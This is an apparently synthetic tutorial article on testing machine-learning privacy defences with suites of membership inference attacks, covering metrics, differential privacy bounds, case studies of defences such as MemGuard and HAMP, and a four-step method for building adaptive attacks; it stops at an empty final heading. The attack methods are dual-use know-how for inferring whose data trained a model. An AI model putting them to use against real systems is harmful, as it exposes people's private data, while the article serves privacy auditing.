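# Testing privacy defences against several membership inference attacks: why one attack is not enough and how to assemble a suite

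## What a membership inference test tells you about a defence

A membership inference attack is a way to guess whether a record the attacker already has, such as a photograph, a hospital discharge form or a passage of text, was in a model's training data. Researchers run these attacks to measure how much a model leaks about the people whose data it was trained on. A privacy defence is any change to a model's training or outputs meant to hide which records were in the training data, and developers of defences run the same attacks to argue that their defences work.

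Learning that a person's record was in a model's training data can reveal private information about them. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, gave the example of a hospital that trains a model on the records of patients with some disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has the disease. The earliest attack of this kind, which Homer and colleagues published in 2008, used a person's genome and the published averages of a genetic study to tell whether that person belonged to the study's group of people with a particular condition. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, recount that history and add that membership inference is popular partly because it is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, which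 makes it the easiest way to find leaks that may point to something worse, such as the extraction of whole training records.

### The guessing game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it (the target model) and flips a coin. The attacker receives a random record from the training set (a member) if the coin lands heads, or a fresh record from the same population (a non-member) if it lands tails. The attacker may query the model and draw more records from the population, then guesses whether the record is a member. Because members and non-members come from the same population, an attacker who learns nothing from the model will be right half the time on average.

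Most membership inference attacks compute a score for a record from the model's output and guess "member" if the score is above a threshold. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes this as a common blueprint. The simplest score comes from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the record's correct label. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the usual loss is −log p, which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss suggests membership.

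The attacker still has to learn what scores members typically get, without knowing which records the target model was trained on. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, which imitate the target. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data and trains several shadow models on chosen portions of them, so the attacker knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker then labels each shadow model's outputs "in" or "out", depending on whether the record was in that model's training data, trains a classifier to tell the two apart, and applies it to the target model. Shokri and colleagues reached median accuracies of 94% against models built by Google's commercial service and 74% against models built by Amazon's, each trained on 10,000 shopping records.

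Using one loss threshold for all records is crude, because some records are much harder to learn than others. A typical picture of a horse gets a low loss from any decent model, whether or not the picture was in its training data, while a strange one may get a high loss unless the model has memorised it. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and compared each picture's losses in models trained on it with its losses in the other models. Both groups of losses varied from picture to picture, and the gap between them was much wider for some pictures than for others, so a loss that strongly suggests membership for one picture can be no evidence of it for another.

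The loss attack is good at identifying non-members but nearly useless for identifying members, even where it is most confident. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, a guess of "member" was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip. Among the 1% with the highest losses, a guess of "non-member" was right every time. Later attacks compare the target model's result on each record with the shadow models' results on the same record. The best known of these is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA.

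### Measuring an attack

Suppose an evaluator tests an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Ten of the members are unusual records, and the attack scores them above all the other records. Its scores for the remaining 1,990 records are random. The evaluator sets the threshold just low enough to flag one non-member. The attack then flags the ten unusual members and, by chance, about one other member.

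| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of members that the attack flags | 11 in 1,000, or 1.1% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags | 1 in 1,000, or 0.1% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR when the threshold lets through one non-member in a thousand | 1.1%, against 0.1% for guessing |
| Balanced accuracy | Share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members | (11 + 999) in 2,000, or 50.5% |
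| AUC | Chance that a random member outscores a random non-member | 0.505, against 0.5 for guessing |
| Precision | Share of flagged records that really are members | 11 in 12, or 92% |

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. In the example, the ten exposed members always score higher than a non-member and the other 990 do so half the time, so the AUC is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Precision needs more care because it depends on how common members are. If only one record in a hundred were a member, the same attack at the same threshold would have a precision of 10%.

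This attack has identified ten people with near certainty, yet anyone who looked only at its AUC or balanced accuracy would conclude that it had failed. Carlini and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first harms anyone. AUC is also flawed because more than half of it comes from thresholds that flag over 50% of non-members, where a flag is very weak evidence of membership.

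Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%, together with the whole curve on logarithmic axes. Measuring at a low FPR changes which attacks look dangerous. On their CIFAR-10 model, the loss attack had a balanced accuracy of 59.4% but a TPR of 0.0% at 0.1% FPR. An attack by Long and colleagues had a lower balanced accuracy, 53.5%, but a TPR of 2.2% at the same FPR. The low-FPR measure has since become standard, and *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links it to European data protection law, under which the test is whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out.

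### Empirical defences and differential privacy

An empirical defence aims to reduce leakage but offers no mathematical guarantee. Some of these defences penalise the model during training whenever a simulated attack succeeds. Others alter the loss or the model's reported confidence, or train the released model on another model's outputs so that it never uses the private labels directly. These defences are attractive because the model usually stays more accurate than it would under a strict guarantee. The evidence that they protect privacy is that attacks on them have failed.

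Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result of training. A randomised training algorithm M satisfies it, with parameters ε and δ, if for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε makes the limit stricter, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual way to train a neural network under this limit is DP-SGD, which caps the size of each record's contribution to every training step and then adds random noise.

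The definition becomes a statement about attacks in one move. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be the set of models for which some attack answers "member". The probability on the left is now the attack's TPR and the one on the right is its FPR, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

*That which we call private* (2019) gives the bound in this form. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that an algorithm is differentially private exactly when every possible test obeys both this bound and the same bound with the two kinds of error swapped.

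The bound means that no attack can detect a member much more often than it wrongly flags a non-member. Because S can be any set, the bound covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and attackers with unlimited computing power and outside knowledge. It also holds for every record separately, so an unusual record has the same guarantee as a typical one. As Aerni and colleagues stress, the two rates in the bound are frequencies over the randomness of training, with the dataset and the record held fixed, not averages over a population.

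*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD, at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Since e² is about 7.39, an attack that falsely reports a given sequence in 0.1% of training runs without it can detect it in at most 0.74% of runs with it. The guarantee is looser than that figure suggests. If a fair coin flip decides whether the sequence is included, an ε of 2 still allows an attacker to guess correctly up to 88% of the time, by a formula used in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020). Once ε passes about 6.9, the bound at 0.1% FPR exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attack. The unit of protection also matters, because the VaultGemma guarantee treats repeated copies of a sequence as separate records.

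Strict guarantees also reduce a model's accuracy. VaultGemma answered 51.8% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a science test, against 71.3% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Because of that gap, people still want empirical defences, which have to be judged by experiment.

### Why a failed attack proves little

How much a defence leaks depends on the best possible attack against it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful attack at any given FPR divides the probability of obtaining this exact model with the record in the training data by the probability of obtaining it without the record. Nobody can calculate those probabilities for a neural network, so LiRA and related attacks replace them with something manageable, such as the distribution of the model's loss on that one record, and lose some information by doing so.

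A measured attack rate is a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve. If an attack flags 5% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, the best attack flags at least 5%. If it flags only 0.1%, it does no better than guessing, and the evaluator learns nothing new about the best attack. An empirical defence has no proven upper limit on attack success, so the best attack's true rate could be anything from 0.1% up.

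DP-SGD puts a provable limit on how well any membership inference attack can do. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) measured how far an attack can fall short of this limit. They trained CIFAR-10 models at ε = 4 and ran a simple loss attack 1,000 times, with a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2%. They then used the differential privacy bound to calculate the smallest ε compatible with these rates, which was 0.31 after allowing for sampling error. This is far below 4, so either the training was much more private than its proof guarantees or the attack was weak.

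To test whether the proven ε was pessimistic, Nasr and colleagues strengthened the attacker in stages. They allowed it to insert a crafted record, then to watch every intermediate model, then to tamper with the training steps, and finally to design the whole dataset. With all these powers, the measured ε matched the proven one, so the proof was not pessimistic against the strongest attacker. Attackers with only realistic access produced a measured ε well below the proven one. Such attackers may be harmless, or nobody may have found their best attack yet. The measured ε is only a lower bound, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

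The evaluator has to choose how much access to grant the attacker, and people disagree about this choice. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that these attacks pose only a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that relying on them leads developers to sacrifice accuracy for needlessly strong defences. Their objection concerns which attacker to worry about, but whichever attacker the evaluator chooses, the failure of a weak version of it is not enough to support a defence.

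*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) retested two published defences, adversarial regularisation and MemGuard. Their developers had attacked them with neural network classifiers and reported attack accuracies between 50.1% and 51.6%. Song and Mittal used simpler attacks that compare quantities such as the model's confidence with a threshold, and reached 58.6% to 74.2%. The largest increase was for MemGuard on a set of Texas hospital records, from 50.3% to 74.2%.

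The same doubt arose on a larger scale with language models. Attacks that used little compute often did no better than chance on them, which might have meant that the models leaked little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA properly, and it clearly beat chance. But its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, so the weakness of the earlier attacks only partly explained their poor results.

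The remedy is to run a suite of several different kinds of attack. At a fixed FPR, the suite's best result is at least as high as that of any single attack in it, and often higher, because the attacks do not all identify the same members. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one attack often exposed members that another missed, and that combining attacks raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10 to five times that of the best single method.

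The suite's best result is only a lower bound on leakage, and its attacks may all miss the same leakage. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, point out that common attacks use knowledge of the population only to set the threshold. They proved, in a simple setting where the "model" is an estimated average, that an attacker who also uses that knowledge to compute the score can succeed where the usual kind fails, although this may take far more reference records than the training set contained. Adding more attacks of the usual kind would not reveal the difference. Jagielski and colleagues considered it hopeless to anticipate all future attacks, and compared privacy testing to cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, which guides the design of ciphers without certifying any as unbreakable.

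## How a defence can pass one attack and fail another

Training on a record changes a model in several ways. The model usually becomes more confident about the record's label and more likely to get it right. It also tends to keep the right label when someone alters the record slightly, for example by shifting a picture a few pixels. Most attacks measure only one of these effects. A defence that removes that effect will defeat the attack, even if the model still depends on the record in ways a different attack can detect.

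Suppose a model labels every member correctly but only 60% of non-members, and its developer hides its confidence by reporting 50% for the top label on every query. An attack that looks for high confidence now does no better than chance. But an attacker who knows the correct labels can guess "member" when the model is right and "non-member" when it is wrong. This identifies all the members and 40% of the non-members correctly, so with equal numbers of each, the attacker is right 70% of the time.

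Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack, because its accuracy depends only on the gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and on fresh test data:

gap attack accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

An evaluator can calculate the gap attack's accuracy from the model's training and test accuracy, which papers on defences often report. Attacks that use the model's confidence should do at least as well, since anyone who sees the confidence for every label also sees which label ranks highest. A confidence attack that does worse than the gap attack is not making full use of the information available to it.

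The gap attack is a poor way to identify individuals. In the example it flags 60% of non-members as members, so it can show that a model leaks but not that any particular person is exposed.

### Two defences that looked almost perfect

Adversarial regularisation trains a model against a simulated attacker. In *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) alternated between training an attack network and training the model. The attack network receives the model's confidence for each label, together with the correct label, and learns to tell training records from a separate reference set. The model then takes a training step that reduces both its prediction loss and the probability that the attack network assigns to the training records being members. A parameter λ sets the weight of privacy against accuracy.

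They argued that, with powerful enough networks, this process ends with the model's outputs following the same distribution for members and non-members, so that no attack on those outputs can do better than guessing. In their experiments, attack accuracy fell from 67.6% to 51.6% on Purchase100, a set of shopping records sorted into 100 types of customer, and from 63% to 51.0% on Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records. The defence lowered test accuracy by about four points on each.

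The accuracies that Nasr and colleagues reported cast doubt on this conclusion. Their defended Purchase100 model was right on 92.2% of its training records and 76.5% of test records, so the gap attack would have reached 57.9%. If training had reached the end point the theory describes, the two accuracies would have been equal. Their attack also did badly on one undefended model trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It scored 53.2%, while the gap attack would have scored 77%.

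Part of the shortfall may come from the accuracy formula, which averages the probability that the attack network assigned to the right answer. A network that gave every member a 0.52 probability of membership and every non-member 0.48 would score only 52%, although a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two groups perfectly.

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) proposed a defence that alters a model's answers without changing the model. The defender trains an attack classifier that uses the model's confidences to estimate the probability that a record is a member. For each query, the defender looks for the smallest change to the confidences that moves this estimate to 0.5 while keeping the top label the same and the confidences adding up to 1. The defender then applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget. Repeated queries always get the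 same answer, because an attacker who saw both the altered and the original confidences could work out which were genuine.

The defender does not know which classifier the attacker will use, so MemGuard relies on the altered confidences fooling other classifiers too. Jia and colleagues tested this with neural networks and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). With enough distortion, every attack fell to 50% on Location30, a dataset of places people had visited. Two of the attacks took the defence into account. One rounded the confidences to one decimal place to remove small changes, and the other trained on both original and altered confidences.

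None of these attacks could tell whether the model's prediction was right. The standard neural network attack and the random forest first sorted the confidences from highest to lowest, which discards which label each number belonged to, and the two adapted attacks were variants of the same neural network attack. MemGuard leaves the predictions unchanged by design, so it doesn't affect the gap attack, which guesses that a record was in the training set if the model classifies it correctly. The Location30 model was right on all its training records and 60.3% of test records, which gives the gap attack an accuracy of 69.8%. The same calculation gives 74.2% for Texas100.

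### What four simple attacks found

The threshold attacks that Song and Mittal ran against both defences used four different scores:

- **Correctness:** whether the predicted label is right, as in the gap attack.
- **Confidence:** the probability p_y that the model gives to the correct label y.
- **Entropy:** −Σ p_i log p_i over all labels i, which is low when the model puts nearly all its confidence on one label.
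- **Modified entropy:** −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ p_i log(1 − p_i), where the sum runs over the incorrect labels only.

Ordinary entropy does not depend on which label is correct. Suppose there are two labels and the model gives one of them a probability of 99%. The entropy is 0.056 whether that label is right or wrong, but the modified entropy is about 0.0002 if it is right and 9.1 if it is wrong. Since models are rarely both confident and wrong about records they trained on, this difference is useful evidence of membership.

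The confidence attack can also use a separate threshold for each class, set with shadow models. A model may be more confident about some classes than others, so a single threshold does not suit them all. On the Texas100 model with adversarial regularisation, separate thresholds raised the attack's accuracy from 55.5% to 58.6%.

The table gives the attack accuracies that they reported. The first row holds the defence developers' own results.

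| Attack | Adversarial regularisation, Purchase100 | Adversarial regularisation, Texas100 | MemGuard, Location30 | MemGuard, Texas100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' neural networks | 51.6% | 51.0% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| Correctness | 58.1% | 55.1% | 68.7% | 74.2% |
| Confidence | 59.4% | 58.6% | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| Entropy | 55.8% | 53.5% | 52.1% | 54.6% |
| Modified entropy | 59.5% | 58.6% | 68.8% | 74.0% |
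| Best attack with no defence | 67.6% | 67.8% | 81.1% | 79.4% |

On the Texas100 model with MemGuard, the entropy attack was right 54.6% of the time and the correctness attack 74.2%. An evaluator who ran only the entropy attack would have concluded that MemGuard almost worked. The correctness attack was equally accurate with and without MemGuard, because MemGuard never changes a predicted label. MemGuard did remove most of the extra evidence in the confidences, which had added about five percentage points to attack accuracy on Texas100 and twelve on Location30.

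Adversarial regularisation also reduced leakage, but no more than early stopping, a much simpler method. Song and Mittal stopped training an ordinary Purchase100 model early, when its test accuracy was 76.4%, against 76.6% for the defended model. Their best attack was right 59.2% of the time on the early-stopped model and 59.5% on the defended one. Any defence that lowers accuracy should therefore be compared with early stopping at the same accuracy.

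Song and Mittal argue that the adapted attacks on MemGuard failed because the simulated attacker expected noise but did not fully use the defender's method. Rounding cannot undo a large change, and classifiers trained to resist altered inputs often fail on new ones. They recommend letting the attacker adapt after the defence is fixed, by applying the complete defence to the shadow models and setting the attack's thresholds on their defended answers.

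### Attacks that use only the predicted label

The gap attack treats all correctly labelled records alike, so it cannot tell which of them are members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed how to rank those records without using the model's confidence scores, by querying altered copies of each record and checking whether the label changes.

The idea is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple model that computes its confidence as σ(w·x + b), where x is the record, w and b are learned numbers and σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. The distance from x to the decision boundary, where the predicted label flips, is

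(w·x + b) / ‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(confidence) / ‖w‖.

In a linear model, a record with 90% confidence lies 2.2/‖w‖ from the boundary, and one with 99% confidence lies 4.6/‖w‖ from it. An attacker can therefore recover the hidden confidence, up to a constant, by measuring how far a record must move before its label flips. Neural networks are not linear, but they behave roughly linearly close to a given record, so the same measurement should work approximately.

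Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried several ways to measure this robustness. One attack rotates a picture a few degrees each way, or shifts it by a few pixels, and feeds the pattern of right and wrong labels to a small classifier trained on a shadow model. This attack needs only a handful of queries. Another uses an existing algorithm, HopSkipJump, which starts from a wrongly labelled picture and moves along the decision boundary towards the record. It needs about 2,500 queries but measures the record's distance from the boundary more precisely. For data with no natural equivalent of rotation, such as shopping records, a third attack flips entries at random in many copies of the record and counts how often the model still gives the right label.

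On an undefended CIFAR-100 model, the boundary attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used the full confidences and 83.5% for the gap attack. Combining the boundary attack with shifted copies raised its accuracy to 89.2%. The labels therefore revealed almost all the membership information that the confidences did.

"Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks" introduced the term "confidence masking" for defences that hide or distort a model's confidences but leave its labels largely unchanged. MemGuard is one example. On the location data, it cut the accuracy of the confidence attack from 92.6% to 50.0%, but the random-flip attack, which uses only labels, stayed at 89.2%. On the shopping data, the confidence attack fell from 86.1% to 50.0%, while the random-flip attack stayed at 87.4%. Label-only attacks were within the rules that MemGuard's developers had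 set, because anyone who receives a model's confidences also receives its label. Rounding the confidences or reporting only the highest few has the same weakness.

The random-flip attack did not always beat the gap attack. On Adult, a set of census records, both reached 58.7%, even though the random-flip attack used 10,000 queries per record.

Adversarial regularisation changes the model itself, so it could in principle have blocked these attacks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned it until the confidence attack was within three points of guessing. The label-only attacks still did much better than the confidence attack, though they beat the gap attack by no more than three points. The defence had removed most of the finer evidence but had barely narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend using the gap attack as a warning sign. If a confidence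 attack does much worse than the gap attack, the defence is probably masking confidences.

Ordinary training choices can also help one attack while weakening another. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on shifted copies of each picture, a standard way to improve accuracy on new pictures. With shifts of up to five pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and both the confidence attack and the boundary attack became less accurate. The attack that queries shifted copies became more accurate, because the model had learned those copies too. It was even more accurate than the confidence attack had been against the model trained without shifts. An evaluator who ran only the confidence attack would have concluded that training on shifted copies improved privacy.

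Most of these results measure average accuracy on models that had overfitted small training sets, so they do not show that a label-only attacker can be sure about an individual. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a newer label-only attack, notes that earlier ones typically need many queries and do not easily reach a high TPR at a low FPR. A defence that masks confidences might therefore still stop the attacks that matter most.

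### HAMP

Chen and Pattabiraman (2023) designed HAMP, the defence in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, with label-only attacks in mind. They reasoned that all known attacks exploit a model's overconfidence on its training data, so they trained the model to be less confident. Ordinary training pushes the model towards 100% confidence in the correct label, whereas HAMP uses a lower target and spreads the remaining probability over the other labels. It also penalises confident predictions during training.

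HAMP then alters the model's answers. For each query, it generates a random input, takes the model's confidences on that input and rearranges them to match the original ranking of labels, so the user receives the original ranking but not the original confidences. If the original confidences are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 and the random ones are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the user receives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

Chen and Pattabiraman tested HAMP far more thoroughly than earlier developers had tested their defences. They ran nine attacks on five datasets, including label-only attacks and LiRA. For each defence, they trained 128 shadow models and applied the complete defence to them. Under the best attack in each case, the average TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 13.48% without a defence to 0.8% with HAMP, while test accuracy fell by less than half a point.

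Yet their own measurements showed that the defended model still behaved differently on members. When they randomly altered CIFAR-100 pictures, the undefended model labelled 64.4% of the altered training pictures and 46.1% of the altered test pictures correctly. With HAMP, the figures were 55.1% and 46.4%. HAMP reduced the gap from about 18 points to 9, but an attack could still use it.

Aerni and colleagues retrained HAMP on CIFAR-10, choosing the most private settings that kept test accuracy at 88%. LiRA reached a TPR of 2.1% at 0.1% FPR. They also queried the model on 18 fixed variants of each picture, flipped and shifted, and recorded only whether each predicted label was right. They fitted a logistic regression on the shadow models' outputs to predict membership from those 18 results. This attack nearly tripled LiRA's TPR, and its TPR reached 28.5% on pictures chosen to be especially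 exposed.

Calibration may help explain why this attack succeeded when the label-only attacks in HAMP's original evaluation had found so little. The original attacks learned a common rule for many records, such as one threshold on the distance to the boundary. Aerni and colleagues instead used the shadow models to learn how the labels for the targeted picture change when it is a member, much as LiRA does with confidences. With this calibration, a picture that almost any model would label correctly after a shift no longer looks like a member. The two evaluations also used different models, settings and datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. But it does show that including a label-only attack in an evaluation is not enough if the attack is weak.

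They also attacked a version of HAMP that kept the changes to training but reported its true confidences. LiRA found about ten times as much leakage in this version as in the full defence. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from altering the reported confidences, which the label-only attack could partly bypass. They expect that label-only attacks that use more computation would detect more of the leakage.

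### Leaks outside the final answer

In self-supervised training, a model learns in two stages, and most of the memorisation can happen in the stage that standard attacks barely test. The first stage uses pictures without labels to train an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. The contrastive loss is lower when the encoder gives similar features to two altered versions of the same picture and different features to different pictures. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while a simple classifier learns to predict labels from these features.

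Aerni and colleagues included this method, which was not designed mainly as a privacy defence, to show what happens when an evaluator runs a standard attack on an unusual training method. LiRA normally uses the loss on the correct label, but here that loss trained only the final classifier, so they replaced it with a score based on the contrastive loss. To compute the score, they made two randomly altered versions of each picture, measured how similar the model's outputs for them were, and averaged this over six repetitions.

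The results depend on what the attacker can access. For SimCLR, one method of training the encoder, the new score raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 5.8% to 7.1% when the attacker saw only the final classifier's outputs. With direct access to the encoder, the TPR was about three times the original figure. For MoCo, another training method, the TPR rose from 2.0% to 3.6% with only the classifier's outputs and to 23.6% with access to the encoder. MoCo looked safer than SimCLR under standard LiRA, but it leaked more when the attacker had access to the encoder.

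The encoder figures matter if the developer publishes the encoder, which developers often do so that others can reuse its features. If outsiders can query only the classifier, the relevant figures are 7.1% and 3.6%, although a better attack through the classifier may exist. The score used only half the contrastive loss and ignored how the encoder separates different pictures.

A record can also leak through queries about other records. The defence SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate them. For each training record, the final model learns only from the models that were not trained on it. SELENA's developers proved that the 25 models' answers, combined in this way, reveal nothing about a record's membership if the attacker queries only that record. Aerni and colleagues confirmed this by deliberately mislabelling some pictures and querying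 them, which worked no better than guessing. But when they queried the most similar other picture in the dataset, the attack clearly beat guessing. The models trained on a mislabelled picture tended to give its wrong label to similar pictures, and the final model learned from those answers.

### How to adapt an attack to a defence

Aerni and colleagues compare these failures with the history of defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Many of those defences also looked strong until someone attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. An adaptive attack starts from the same knowledge, and an evaluator can build one in four steps.

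1. **List what the defence changes.** Go through the labels used in training, the loss, the stages of training and the answers that users receive. Then switch off each part in turn and rerun a standard attack. If most of the protection disappears along with a change to the answers, as it did with HAMP, the defence is probably masking confidences.

2. **List what still depends on the record.** Begin with the gap between training and test accuracy, which takes a minute to calculate. Then consider the labels of altered copies, especially any alterations used during training, the answers on similar records, and the output of every stage that the attacker can reach. A proof or an argument for the defence is a good guide here, because it usually names the queries that it covers. SELENA's proof covered queries on the record itself, which pointed to its neighbours.

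3. **Attack what remains.** Turn the remaining signal into a score, and use shadow models to learn how that score behaves for members and non-members. The shadow models need the complete defence, including any changes to their answers. Where there are enough of them, calibrate the score separately for each record. The attacker should know how the defence works but should get only the access that a real attacker would have.

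4. **Check that the attack works without the defence.** An attack that cannot find members in an undefended model says nothing about the defence when it fails. The attack should at least match the gap attack on balanced accuracy and, where possible, come close to published results on the same data. This check needs care when the defence creates the signal. A contrastive score has little to measure in an ordinary classifier, so the evaluator could test it on an encoder trained for far too long on very few pictures, where the leak should be large.

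The third step can fail even when the evaluator has followed the others. Aerni and colleagues also studied a defence that trains the released model only on synthetic images. They suspected that a specialised attack could exploit this indirect training, but when they tried to build one, they could not beat standard LiRA. The evaluator should then report which attacks they tried and how each performed without the defence, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

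## Choosing the attacks for the suite

Before choosing attacks, an evaluator should decide what the attacker can see. Some services return only a predicted label, while others also return the confidence for every label. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can inspect its internal calculations and also run every attack that needs only confidences or labels. If the developer plans to release the defended model in several ways, the evaluator should test the version that reveals the most.

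### What the attacker knows

The attacker's data matters as much as the attacker's access. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) assumes an attacker who can draw records from the same population as the training data and run the same training algorithm, both of which shadow-model attacks require. *A Cautionary Tale* (2023) notes that attacks become much more powerful when the attacker holds population data or already knows some of the training records. At the extreme, the attacker knows every training record except the one in question and can retrain the model without it. This assumption is acceptable in an audit, but it is too strong for most real attackers.

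An outsider may also guess the training procedure wrongly, but this often weakens the attack only slightly. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34, a common type of image classifier, with shadow models of a slightly different size, the TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 5% to 4%. Shadow models trained on separate records from the same population worked as well as those trained on overlapping records, but using records from a different population lowered the TPR. Someone testing a defence usually knows the training procedure and should copy it exactly.

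Every attack also has settings, above all its threshold. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to choose them. In audit mode, the evaluator uses the true membership labels of the target model's records to find the settings that work best. In attack mode, the evaluator chooses the settings on shadow models without using those labels, as an outsider would have to.

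The choice of mode can greatly change an attack's accuracy. On a CIFAR-100 model, LiRA's accuracy was 74.2% in audit mode and 67.5% in attack mode, while an attack based on quantile regression scored 80.5% in both. Chen and colleagues recommend quantile regression for attack mode because it is stable. But on ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy fell from 57.3% in audit mode to 51.1% in attack mode, while LiRA's fell by less than a percentage point.

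Audit mode is the safer choice for judging a defence, because a badly set threshold can make a leaky model look private. An evaluator who tries every threshold and reports the TPR at 0.1% FPR is already working in audit mode, whereas a real attacker must choose a threshold in advance. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, object that audit mode gives an outside attacker an unrealistic advantage. When they set LiRA's thresholds on shadow models and assumed that at most 10% of the records were members, its nearly perfect precision often fell substantially. A thorough evaluation therefore also reports results in attack mode, to estimate what an outsider could achieve.

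### Thresholds and trained classifiers

The attacks that need the least computation compare one number from the target model with a threshold. The loss attack and the confidence attack are equivalent if they use one threshold for all records, because the loss depends only on the confidence in the correct label. Modified entropy also accounts for how the model spreads its confidence over the wrong labels.

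An evaluator can set a loss threshold without any shadow models by using known non-members. With 10,000 of them, a threshold at the tenth-lowest loss gives an FPR of about 0.1%. "Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models" calls this Attack P, for "population". Setting a separate threshold for each class, as Song and Mittal recommend, requires at least one shadow model.

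Theory helps explain why such a simple attack does well on average. If the model and the record are both random, the best possible test is, under certain assumptions, approximately a fixed threshold on the loss. But such a threshold rarely identifies members with confidence. When Carlini and colleagues ran the modified entropy attack on their own models, its TPR at 0.1% FPR was only 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on CIFAR-100.

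A trained attack classifier, such as Shokri and colleagues', can work with a single shadow model, but more models do not necessarily make it strong. With 256 shadow models, their attack reached a TPR of 0.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100 at the same FPR. Song and Mittal add that these classifiers can fail simply because the evaluator chose the wrong learning rate or number of layers. They can, however, combine many kinds of evidence, and several newer attacks use one as their last step.

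### Difficulty calibration

Difficulty calibration adjusts a record's score for how hard the record is to predict. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, subtract the record's average score in shadow models from its score in the target model:

calibrated score = score in target model − average score in shadow models.

Suppose the score is the negative loss, and two records both have a loss of 0.1 in the target model. One has an average loss of 0.15 in the shadow models, so its calibrated score is 0.05. The other averages 2.1, so its score is 2.0. The target model does much better on the second record than the shadow models do, which suggests that the record was in its training data.

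Watson and colleagues mostly used a single shadow model. On CIFAR-10, calibration raised the AUC of the loss attack from 0.676 to 0.731 but lowered its accuracy from 71.2% to 65.7%. On CIFAR-100, both measures fell.

*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) explains why calibration can do harm. The plain loss attack would never classify a non-member with a loss of 2 in the target model as a member. But if that record's average loss in the shadow models is 3, its calibrated score is 1.0, well above that of the first record in the example. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) therefore trains a classifier on the raw score, the calibrated score, the record's label and information about its neighbours. An evaluator can get some of the same benefit by running both a calibrated and an uncalibrated attack.

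### LiRA step by step

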